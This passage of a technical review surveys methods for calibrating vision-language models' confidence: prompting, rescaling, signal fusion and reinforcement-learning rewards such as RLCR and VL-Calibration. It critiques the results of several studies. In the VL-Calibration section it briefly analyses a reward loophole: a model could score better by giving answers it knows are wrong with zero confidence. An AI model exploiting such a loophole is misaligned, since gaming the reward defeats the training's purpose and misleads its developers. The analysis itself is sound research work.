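Grouping the prompt endings by accuracy keeps the search from choosing one that lowers ECE by making the answers worse. Chen and colleagues suggest hedged wording for overconfident models and firmer wording ("This answer must be") for underconfident ones. They report that combining the search with rescaling worked better in some cases, but they describe the gains only in general terms.

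If a search tries many prompt endings and keeps the one with the lowest ECE, the choice will be partly due to chance, because ECE is noisy on small samples. The chosen ending therefore needs to be checked on new questions. The search also needs labelled answers, and when those are available, rescaling is simpler.

### Questioning the model repeatedly

Du and colleagues, in their 2025 medical study, borrowed from criminal interrogation. The method has three stages:

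1. The VLM answers a question and states its confidence from 0 to 10, after a warning that it will be punished for confident wrong answers.
2. The evaluator challenges the answer, saying it doesn't seem right, or asks the model to explain it. The model writes a reply.
3. A second model, the text-only Llama 3 8B Instruct, receives the question, the answer, the stated confidence and the reply. It then sets a new confidence and gives its reasons.

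For the chest CT scan that supposedly contained a liver, the VLM lowers its confidence from 10 to 9 when threatened with punishment. When challenged, it apologises and points out that the image is a chest scan, and the second model lowers the confidence to 7. Du and colleagues' diagram labels this "Well-Calibrated!", but 7 out of 10 is still high for a wrong answer.

The next table shows their results, averaged over the three sets of medical questions. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC. The full method here includes the threat and the challenge but not the request to explain.

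| Model | Plain | Threat only | Top-K | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0.443 / 0.495 | 0.425 / 0.498 | 0.427 / 0.500 | 0.262 / 0.551 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.327 / 0.564 | 0.330 / 0.569 | 0.328 / 0.516 | 0.181 / 0.570 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.274 / 0.519 | 0.285 / 0.496 | 0.397 / 0.471 | 0.198 / 0.553 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.256 / 0.496 | 0.286 / 0.499 | 0.196 / 0.608 | 0.145 / 0.593 |

(For Molmo, the paper prints average ECEs of 0.277 with the plain prompt and 0.309 with the threat, but its own figures for the three sets average to 0.274 and 0.285.)

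The full method cut ECE by about 40% on average, more than any single prompt in these studies. The threat alone made almost no difference. Most of the improvement seems to come from the challenge, which gave LLaVA-NeXT an average ECE of 0.179 without the threat, about the same as with it.

AUROC improved much less, and for LLaVA-NeXT hardly at all. The second model never sees the image, so it can only judge how convincing the exchange sounds. If a VLM apologises whenever someone challenges it, its reply is weak evidence of whether the first answer was right. The second model could lower ECE just by giving lower numbers. Du and colleagues didn't compare their method with a simple rescaling, which would have lowered the numbers without any questioning.

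### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for image classifiers, divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose the logits for four options are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The top option has a probability of 0.81 with $T = 1$, 0.55 with $T = 2$, and 0.98 with $T = 0.5$. The top option stays the same at every temperature, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

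To choose $T$, the evaluator collects $M$ questions with known answers and minimises the negative log-likelihood,

$$\min_T \; -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_{y_i}(x_i; T),$$

where $p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$ is the rescaled probability of the correct option for question $i$. A model that gives wrong options high probabilities pays a large penalty, which pushes $T$ above 1.

Chen and colleagues report that temperature scaling was highly effective for VLMs on MMBench, especially those with the worst initial calibration.

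This temperature is different from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Dang and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the ECE of stated confidence on MMMU-Pro from about 0.56 to 0.46, but had little effect on most other benchmarks.

Stated confidence has no logits to divide. The usual alternative is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the confidence $c$ itself:

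$$f(c) = \sigma(ac + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If a model is right 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence and 50% of the time when it states 75%, the fitted values are about $a = 4.24$ and $b = -3.18$. A stated confidence of 85% on a new answer then becomes 60%. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down instead of a smooth curve. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of the bin it falls in.

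*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* compared these methods with prompting. The researchers split the questions into five parts and always tested a correction on questions that they hadn't used to fit it. These are the ECEs of stated confidence, averaged over the 7–8B models:

| Correction | Yes/no questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| Platt scaling | 0.038 | 0.042 |
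| Isotonic regression | 0.029 | 0.035 |

Even the best prompt left an ECE of 0.356 on the open-ended questions, about eight times the ECE after Platt scaling. The study recommends rescaling as a minimum for anyone who uses these models in medicine, which seems right because rescaling takes little computation.

The researchers mainly relied on adaptive calibration error (ACE), a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. ACE fell much less, from 0.243 to 0.109 on yes/no questions with Platt scaling. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because each test part has about 134 yes/no questions, and with ten bins, even perfectly calibrated scores would have an ACE of about 0.1 by chance.

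Platt scaling probably achieved the very low ECEs partly by turning most of the yes/no confidences into numbers close to the model's overall accuracy. Before rescaling, the AUROC of stated confidence on these questions was between 0.52 and 0.60 for the three models. A score that separates right answers from wrong ones that poorly must have nearly the same calibrated value for every question.

### What the labelled questions have to look like

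All these corrections go wrong if the gap between confidence and accuracy changes, as it did for Qwen3-VL 8B between two collections of medical questions. The rescaled scores don't show this change. If a model states 90% on every question, rescaling turns each 90% into the same corrected number, even if the model's accuracy has changed.

The questions used to fit a correction should resemble those it will be applied to in subject, difficulty, format and image quality. A model update or a new prompt can also change the gap between confidence and accuracy, in which case the correction would need refitting.

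The number of labels matters less. With 25 answers, the standard error of a model's measured accuracy is about ten points, and with 100 it is about five. Both errors are small compared with an overconfidence of 30 or 40 points. In the medical study, a correction with three fitted parameters achieved most of its benefit with 10–25 labelled examples, and the results levelled off at around 100–200.

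### Why rescaling can't improve discrimination

Let $f$ be a strictly increasing function, which is what Platt scaling fits when $a$ is positive. For any right answer $i$ and wrong answer $j$,

$$c_i > c_j \iff f(c_i) > f(c_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_i = c_j \iff f(c_i) = f(c_j).$$

AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it is exactly the same after rescaling.

A clinic that sends the least confident fifth of a model's answers to a doctor will send the same answers before and after Platt scaling. Rescaling helps if the clinic instead sends answers below a fixed confidence threshold, such as 90%, because answers given 90% confidence are then correct about 90% of the time.

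The proof doesn't cover all the other methods:

- Isotonic regression can map different scores to the same value. The new ties can change AUROC slightly. In the medical study, the changes for the three 7–8B models were at most about 0.01.
- Histogram binning can reorder answers if a bin with higher confidence turns out to have lower accuracy.
- Platt scaling reverses the order if the fitted $a$ is negative, which turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$. This could even help when confidence is worse than chance. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.36 on ConBench, and reversing it would give 0.64.

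Temperature scaling is more subtle. With two options, the top probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a higher difference always gives a higher confidence and the order can't change. With more options, it can, because $T$ acts on all the logits and not on the top probability alone. Consider two questions with four options each:

| Logits | Top probability, $T = 1$ | Top probability, $T = 2$ |
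|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 3, 2, −5, −5 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The first question has higher confidence than the second at $T = 1$ but lower confidence at $T = 2$, because its three weak alternatives gain probability as the temperature rises, while the second question has only one serious rival. This reversal worsens the ranking of the pair if the model answered only the first question correctly, and improves it if the model answered only the second correctly. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC, but it has only one adjustable parameter and adds no information about which answers are right.

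### Adding information from the image

A correction needs information beyond the original score to deliberately change how answers rank by confidence. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* uses a hallucination score called VASE, introduced in an earlier paper. The model answers each question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered version that keeps its medical meaning. VASE groups the answers by meaning, contrasts the two sets and measures how spread out the resulting distribution is. A high score suggests that the answer isn't well grounded in the image.

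The researchers then extended Platt scaling to two inputs, the confidence $c$ and the hallucination score $h$:

$$f(c,h) = \sigma(ac + bh + d).$$

Ordinary Platt scaling gives two answers with 95% stated confidence the same calibrated confidence, but hallucination-aware calibration gives a lower one to the answer with the higher hallucination score. In all 160 fits, the coefficient $a$ on the stated confidence $c$ was at least zero and the coefficient $b$ on the hallucination score $h$ was at most zero, as one would hope. A second version multiplies $c$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $h$ grows, so it can only lower the confidence.

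These are the AUROCs on open-ended questions with the two-input version of Platt scaling. "Agreement" is the study's confidence based on 20 sampled answers.

| Model | Stated | Stated + VASE | Agreement | Agreement + VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.710 | 0.771 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.614 | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.789 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.603 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.725 |

The method raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across all eight models. The gain was 7.3 points for open-ended questions and 10.1 points for stated confidence on those questions. Calibration error was about as low as with ordinary Platt scaling.

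It is less clear that the gain comes from checking the image, because VASE uses 20 sampled answers and so also captures how much the model's answers vary. For InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT, agreement alone had a higher AUROC than stated confidence combined with VASE, so a user who can draw 20 samples might get most of the benefit for these two models without altering any images. But adding VASE to agreement still helped for all three models, and helped most for Qwen3-VL. Replacing VASE with semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings without altering the image, lowered AUROC.

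Results on yes/no questions were inconsistent. For agreement, AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.639 for Qwen3-VL 8B but didn't improve for LLaVA-NeXT 7B. VASE's correlation with correctness was only about −0.2 on these questions, compared with nearly −0.5 on open-ended ones. Replacing VASE with the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" raised AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.063 for InternVL3 8B.

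The 20 extra replies use about 162 output tokens per open-ended question, four times as many as a plain answer with a stated confidence. They can run in parallel, so the user doesn't necessarily wait longer.

### Combining stated and token-based confidence

When a model returns its token probabilities, they provide a second signal that takes less computation. These probabilities often disagree with the model's stated confidence, so Dang and colleagues combine the two into a single estimate. Their method works on multiple-choice questions and needs no access to the model's weights.

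For the option with the highest token probability, let $p$ be that probability and $s$ the confidence the model states for the same option. The method first measures how well they agree:

$$\kappa = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(p-s)^2}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly the score falls as the two move apart. It is 1 if $p$ and $s$ are equal. The method then adds two measures of how concentrated the token probabilities are: the margin $m$ between the top two options and the entropy $H$, which is highest when all options are equally likely. A logistic function combines all five:

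$$\hat q = \sigma\bigl(b + w_1\,\ell(p) + w_2\,\ell(s) + w_3\,\ell(\kappa) + w_4\,m - w_5\,H\bigr), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Here $\ell(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$ is the log-odds, which spreads out values near 0 and 1. A probability of 0.90 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The method fits the weights and $b$ on labelled questions and keeps every weight at zero or above. The fusion is therefore monotone, meaning that a stronger signal never lowers the estimate. If only $p$ is used, the method reduces to a form of Platt scaling.

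The estimate $\hat q$ depends on several signals, so the AUROC proof doesn't apply and the method can reorder answers. But the agreement score doesn't fit the monotone design well, because it is as high when both signals are at 30% as when both are at 90%, and agreement on 30% is no reason to think the answer is right.

Dang and colleagues tested the method on the seven models and six benchmarks from their comparison of the two signals. The table compares the fused score with whichever single signal did better, for two of the models:

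| Benchmark | ECE, MiniCPM-V 2.6 | AUROC, MiniCPM-V 2.6 | ECE, InternVL3.5 8B | AUROC, InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.019 → 0.016 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.045 → 0.032 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| MMBench | 0.051 → 0.036 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.056 → 0.034 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| AI2D | 0.042 → 0.036 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.092 → 0.038 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| ConBench | 0.110 → 0.090 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.131 → 0.059 | 0.83 → 0.83 |
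| MMStar | 0.171 → 0.068 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.201 → 0.071 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.265 → 0.085 | 0.58 → 0.46 | 0.419 → 0.024 | 0.70 → 0.60 |

Fusion lowered ECE in 23 of 24 cases across these two models, InternVL2.5, and Qwen2.5-VL. The largest gains were on the hardest benchmarks, where the single signals were worst. On ScienceQA, where the single signals were already good, fusion sometimes made calibration slightly worse, raising ECE by 0.021 for GPT-4o and 0.018 for Phi-3.5-Vision.

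The results don't consistently support the abstract's claim that failure prediction, meaning the separation of right answers from wrong ones, also improves. AUROC rose in 12 of the same 24 cases, fell in 10 and stayed the same in two. GPT-4o's fell slightly on MMBench and MMStar.

The worst losses are on MMMU-Pro, where MiniCPM-V's fused score separated right from wrong answers slightly worse than chance. Some of the paper's numbers for this benchmark look unreliable, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The fused score can lose because it is compared with whichever signal turned out better on each benchmark, while its own weights are fitted on the labelled questions. Still, the fit could have given the token probabilities almost no weight. Perhaps it didn't because the labelled questions were too few or too different from the test questions.

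The method's last step shifts $b$ until the mean of $\hat q$ equals the model's accuracy. The shift doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't affect AUROC. It should also do nothing on the questions used for fitting, because a logistic fit with a free $b$ already makes the mean equal the accuracy. The step can only matter when the accuracy comes from other questions. To know that accuracy, a user would need labels for some of the new questions. If Dang and colleagues took it from the test questions, their ECEs are lower than a user without such labels would get.

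## Can models be trained to state calibrated confidence about images?

Training can make a VLM's stated confidence much more accurate, at least for small open models answering questions with short, checkable answers. The most successful method so far, VL-Calibration, brought Qwen3-VL 8B to an average ECE of 0.071 on thirteen benchmarks. It also raised the model's AUROC from 0.553 to 0.764, which rescaling the confidence scores can't do. Training on deliberately damaged images has left most of the miscalibration.

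### A reward for honest numbers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries several replies, software scores each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, training doesn't reward accurate confidence. The usual fix is to subtract a Brier penalty from the score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome.

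Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence $c$. The penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$L(c) = p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c = p$. The model therefore does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

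The square in the Brier penalty is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be $p + (1-2p)c$, which keeps falling as $c$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half. A model that is right 70% of the time would then have an expected penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if stating the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score, as it is with the Brier penalty.

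The Brier penalty can't be the whole reward, though. An honest model expects to pay $p(1-p)$, which is zero when it is sure to be right but also when it is sure to be wrong. It could avoid any penalty by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. RLCR, a method for text-only models, therefore adds a point for a right answer:

$$R = a - (c-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest model now expects $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so a better answer always earns more.

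RLCR and most of the methods below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of replies, often eight. GRPO compares each reply's reward with the group's average, then makes the replies that did better more likely and the rest less likely. With the reward above, a right answer gets 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%, while a wrong one gets −0.81 at 90% and −0.25 at 50%. Training needs an answer key but no labels for how confident the model should have been.

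### Models rarely try low numbers

GRPO can only compare confidence scores that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies to each of many text-only math questions from three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B). Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

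They show mathematically why this slows learning. Suppose the model chooses among confidence values $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with probabilities $\pi_i$, which come from logits $\eta_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the model's average reward, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training pushes a model toward a better confidence number in proportion to how often the model already states that number. If an answer is right 60% of the time, and the model states 95% in 99 of 100 replies and 60% in the other, the push toward 60% is about 0.0012. If the model stated both numbers equally often, the push would be 0.031, about 25 times as large. In 92% of groups of eight replies, the model that rarely states 60% would state 95% every time, which leaves no other number to compare it with.

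When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the RLCR reward, the model's confidence stayed clustered around a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 that were correct and the reply's own score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were correct, the target is 80% for the correct replies and 30% for the wrong ones. Training then uses equal numbers of replies for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 100%. The model learns the confidence from every reply but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to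 repeat its mistakes.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on eight math benchmarks, the subject it trained on, and eight benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge.

| Training | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
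| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT and RLCR gives the best results on every measure. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on the general benchmarks, so the skill it taught in telling right answers from wrong ones didn't carry over to other subjects. RLCR alone raised AUROC by more than ten points on math, which shows that training is harder, but still possible, when a model starts with a narrow range of stated confidence. VLMs should face the same obstacle, since most state about 90% confidence on nearly every question, but nobody appears to have tested CalibSFT on images.

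*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an earlier experiment that failed for a related reason. The study was pre-registered, meaning the plan and the criteria for success were filed before the data were collected. Its model, Gemma 3 4B, accepts images, but all the questions were text. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the confidence target for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Supervised training then taught the model to state the target after its answer.

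The plan kept only the questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. That removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, so the model trained almost entirely on high ones. On new trivia questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan called for stopping at that point.

The researcher then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. On MMLU, which wasn't used in training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. This second result needs replication because it wasn't part of the plan.

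It also falls well short of calibration. The model stated either 5% or 95% on almost every question. Its 5% answers were right 22.3% of the time and its 95% answers 77.1% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. Both experiments suggest that a model has to see examples of low confidence or try stating it during training before it can use low confidence well.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

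A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading the image or from reasoning badly about a correct reading, and a single confidence score doesn't distinguish the two. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) therefore trains a VLM to rate its visual confidence and its reasoning confidence separately, each from 0 to 10, after it describes what it sees, reasons and answers.

Dividing by ten gives a visual score $v$ and a reasoning score $r$, and the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

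$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v+r}.$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average is. With $v = 0.9$ and $r = 0.3$, the harmonic mean is 0.45 and the ordinary average is 0.60. If either score is zero, the harmonic mean is also zero.

The answer key is enough to supervise the overall confidence, through the same Brier penalty as in RLCR. The visual score needs something else, because the training data don't show whether the model's description of the image is correct. Xiao and colleagues estimate this from the model itself:

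1. They hide a random 80% of the image's patches and compute the model's token probabilities for the same description again.
2. They measure how much the probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The average over the description is $D$. A large $D$ means that the description depended on the image.
3. They compute the average entropy $H$ of the original probabilities, which is low if the model strongly preferred the words it wrote.
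4. They combine the two as $S = \log D - \log H$, with a small constant added to $D$ and $H$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.
5. They standardise $S$ within each training batch and pass it through a sigmoid function, which gives a target $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1.

The target is high when the model relied on the image and was sure of its words. The full reward is

$$R = a - 2(\Phi - a)^2 - 0.4\,(v - \tilde S)^2.$$

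When a reply does worse than its group's average, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in it. VL-Calibration also makes this reduction up to 10% stronger for words in the description that had little support in the image, and up to 10% weaker for words that had a lot.

To check the signal, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 image descriptions by Qwen3-VL 4B. $S$ separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. It did better than the alternatives they tried, including agreement between sampled answers, but it is still noisy.

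Another weakness of the visual target is that standardising within a batch makes its average about 0.5, however accurate the descriptions are. If the average visual score were also 0.5, the average overall confidence could be no higher than 0.67. But the trained 4B model answered 81.6% of new questions from its training collection correctly, with an ECE of 0.026, so its mean confidence there was at least 0.79, which requires an average visual score of at least 0.65. The model must therefore have scored above its visual targets on average to get the overall confidence right, as expected when the overall penalty has five times the weight. Its visual score is better read as a relative signal than as the probability that it saw the image correctly.

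The weight of 2 on the overall penalty also creates a loophole. Without the visual term, an honest model's expected reward is $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.12, but it could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and a reasoning score of zero. The trained models show no sign of having learned to do this, since their accuracy rose. With a weight of 1, as in RLCR, the loophole doesn't exist.

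### How well VL-Calibration worked

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B on 12,000 questions picked at random from ViRL-39K, a varied collection of visual reasoning problems. Training took about 240 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s for the 4B model and about 450 for the 8B model. Computing the probabilities for the masked images added about 11% to the training time.

They also adapted several methods for text-only models, including RLCR, and trained them under the same settings. These are the averages over thirteen benchmarks of math, logic, counting, science and general knowledge:

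| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | none | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | best other method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | none | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | best other method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

RLCR, the strongest of the other methods, accounts for most of the fall in ECE, so the Brier reward transfers well from text to images. VL-Calibration improves on it. Part of the fall in ECE comes from better answers, since accuracy rose by 15 points for the 8B model and 21 for the 4B model. The rise in AUROC is the clearest evidence that the confidence itself became more informative.

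Some of the ECEs for the untrained models can't be right. Qwen3-VL 8B got 51.4% of the Geo3K geometry questions right, so stating 100% confidence on every question would have given it an ECE of 0.486, but the paper lists 0.734. Underconfidence can't explain the difference, because the model would have needed much lower confidence on its right answers than on its wrong ones, and its AUROC was 0.556, slightly above chance. On five other benchmarks, the 8B model's ECE is also higher than overconfidence alone could make it. The text of the paper gives this model an average ECE of 0.204, half the value in the table.

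These errors also affect the earlier comparison between subject areas. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* lists the same scores for the untrained models, so the very high ECE on geometry may be partly a mistake. The comparison between VL-Calibration and RLCR is more reliable, because the ECEs of the trained models are consistent with their accuracies.

VL-Calibration improved calibration unevenly. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model had an ECE of 0.335 after training, against 0.340 for the best other method, and the 8B model had 0.220. On the general-knowledge questions of A-OKVQA, training lowered the 4B model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.017. Xiao and colleagues highlight a larger fall, from 0.112, but that is the score of the best other method.

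They also trained versions of the 4B model with parts of the method left out:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from KL divergence only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
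| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking the model for two confidence scores brought no improvement by itself. The gain came from supervising the visual score with a signal that combined entropy and KL divergence. Either component alone achieved most of the reduction in ECE, but combining them improved accuracy and AUROC. It also kept training stable, because the model's word choices became too predictable with entropy alone and too random with KL divergence alone.

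The method's calibration depends on how much of the image it hides. Masking only 20% of the patches gave an ECE of 0.188, worse than plain RLCR, and masking all of them gave 0.142. Blurring the whole image worked almost as well as hiding 80% of it, with an ECE of 0.105. Replacing the harmonic mean of the two scores with an ordinary average raised the ECE to 0.145.

Another test removed the images from DynaMath, a set of math problems with figures, which made the questions unanswerable. Without the images, mean confidence fell from 92.6% to 69.8% for the untrained 4B model, from 93.7% to 53.2% for RLCR, and from 83.4% to 21.8% for VL-Calibration. VL-Calibration's training never directly rewarded low confidence on missing images, so the model had learned something that applied beyond its training cases.

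Xiao and colleagues report that the improvements over RLCR are statistically significant across five runs. But each run sampled answers from the same trained model, so the runs don't show how much the result would vary if the model were trained again.

### Training on damaged images

VL-Calibration uses masked images only to measure how much a description depends on the picture. Three other methods use damaged images more directly, training the model to lower its confidence when the evidence gets worse.

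The earliest attempt is by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*. They start from questions and answers about images and use two vision programs to find the object each question is about and trace its outline. Then they pick a confidence between 0 and 100% and add noise only to that object, from none at 100% confidence to the maximum at 0%.

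The model learns to state the chosen confidence when the software shows it the damaged picture and asks how certain it is about "the model's answer". Zhao and colleagues found that asking a model about its own answer inflated its confidence. A second stage of preference training teaches it to prefer the chosen number $c$ to $100 - c$. (At 50% the two are the same, so those examples teach nothing.)

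They tested four models on POPE and on AMBER, another test of hallucinations about images. The table shows ECE before and after training.

| Model | POPE, random objects | POPE, misleading objects | AMBER, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.570 → 0.423 | 0.548 → 0.441 | 0.473 → 0.416 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.412 → 0.405 | 0.477 → 0.395 | 0.469 → 0.395 |
| InternVL2 8B | 0.070 → 0.064 | 0.185 → 0.129 | 0.250 → 0.225 |
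| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.180 → 0.095 | 0.379 → 0.240 | 0.395 → 0.288 |

ECE fell in every case but stayed near 0.4 for both Qwen models, likely because the training targets are based on the amount of noise in the image rather than the probability of being right. A model might still recognise a steak 95% of the time under half the maximum noise, yet the method trains it to state 50% confidence.

The paper's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. They measure how often the option with the highest stated confidence is the right one. Before training, Qwen2-VL scored between 4% and 11% on POPE, where the answers are yes or no and guessing would get about half right. Tied or unreadable confidences probably counted as errors. If so, some of the large gains after training come from the model learning the format.

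The location of the noise mattered, since spreading it over the whole image didn't improve calibration. The same training on undamaged pictures didn't either. The training also made stated confidence correlate more strongly with token probabilities. For Qwen2-VL on AMBER's attribute questions, the rank correlation rose from −0.10 to 0.53.

Du and colleagues, whose experiment with noisy images found that token-based confidence barely responds to lost evidence, tried to make it respond. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with GRPO on 1,936 questions, pairing each image with a noisy copy. The noise went where an image-text matching model, CLIP, indicated that the relevant content was. Besides a point for a right answer and one for the format, the reward has two confidence terms:

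$$\alpha \tanh\bigl(\beta\,(C - C')\bigr) + (2a-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}.$$

Here $C$ is the model's score on the original image, $C'$ is its score on the noisy one, $C_{\text{norm}}$ is a normalised version of $C$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The first term grows when confidence is higher on the original image. The second term adds the confidence if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong.

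The second term isn't a proper calibration reward. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, its expected value is $(2p-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$, which is largest at the highest possible confidence when $p$ is above one half and at the lowest when $p$ is below, as with the distance penalty. The term can teach a model to separate likely answers from unlikely ones, but it doesn't favour stating 70% confidence when the chance of being right is 70%.

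Their results on MathVision are as expected from such a reward. The first column is the change in score from the original image, in the score's units.

| Image | Change in score, before → after training | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 → 0 | 0.646 → 0.622 | 0.548 → 0.594 |
| Noise | −0.32 → −1.39 | 0.662 → 0.638 | 0.600 → 0.602 |
| Part hidden | −0.24 → −1.13 | 0.662 → 0.651 | 0.539 → 0.563 |
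| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 → −1.29 | 0.650 → 0.642 | 0.552 → 0.573 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 → −0.86 | 0.654 → 0.631 | 0.600 → 0.617 |

After training, the model's confidence score fell much more when the image got worse, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on the original images fell by only 2.3 points. Accuracy on the same benchmark rose by 3.4 points, from 23.0% to 26.4%, which could by itself explain the lower ECE. Du and colleagues' much larger accuracy gains come mostly from a second component, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check and vote on answers at test time. Accuracy with that component was 38.0% without the confidence training and 42.4% with it.

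Robustness training often has the opposite aim. It pushes a model to give the same output for a damaged image as for the clean one to preserve accuracy, and this also keeps confidence up. The right target depends on whether the model can still answer. If the damage doesn't hide the evidence, confidence should stay the same, and a reward that always favours lower confidence will make the model underconfident on images it can read.

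*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* has the same difficulty. It adds two penalties to GRPO, both for stated confidence. The first compares a right answer with confidence $c_i$ and a wrong answer to the same question with confidence $c_j$:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.05 - (c_i - c_j)\bigr).$$

The penalty disappears once the right answer's confidence is at least five points higher. The second penalty requires confidence to be lower on a damaged copy of an image than on the clean original, by a margin that grows with the damage.

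The training used multiple-choice questions from three collections, with eight kinds of damage. The next table compares ordinary GRPO, which rewards only right answers, with GRPO plus both penalties. It gives averages over six benchmarks at levels of damage from none to severe.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 43.8% → 54.4% | 0.359 → 0.311 | 0.386 → 0.316 |
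| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 51.4% → 58.0% | 0.329 → 0.294 | 0.349 → 0.314 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 62.6% → 63.4% | 0.330 → 0.284 | 0.342 → 0.300 |

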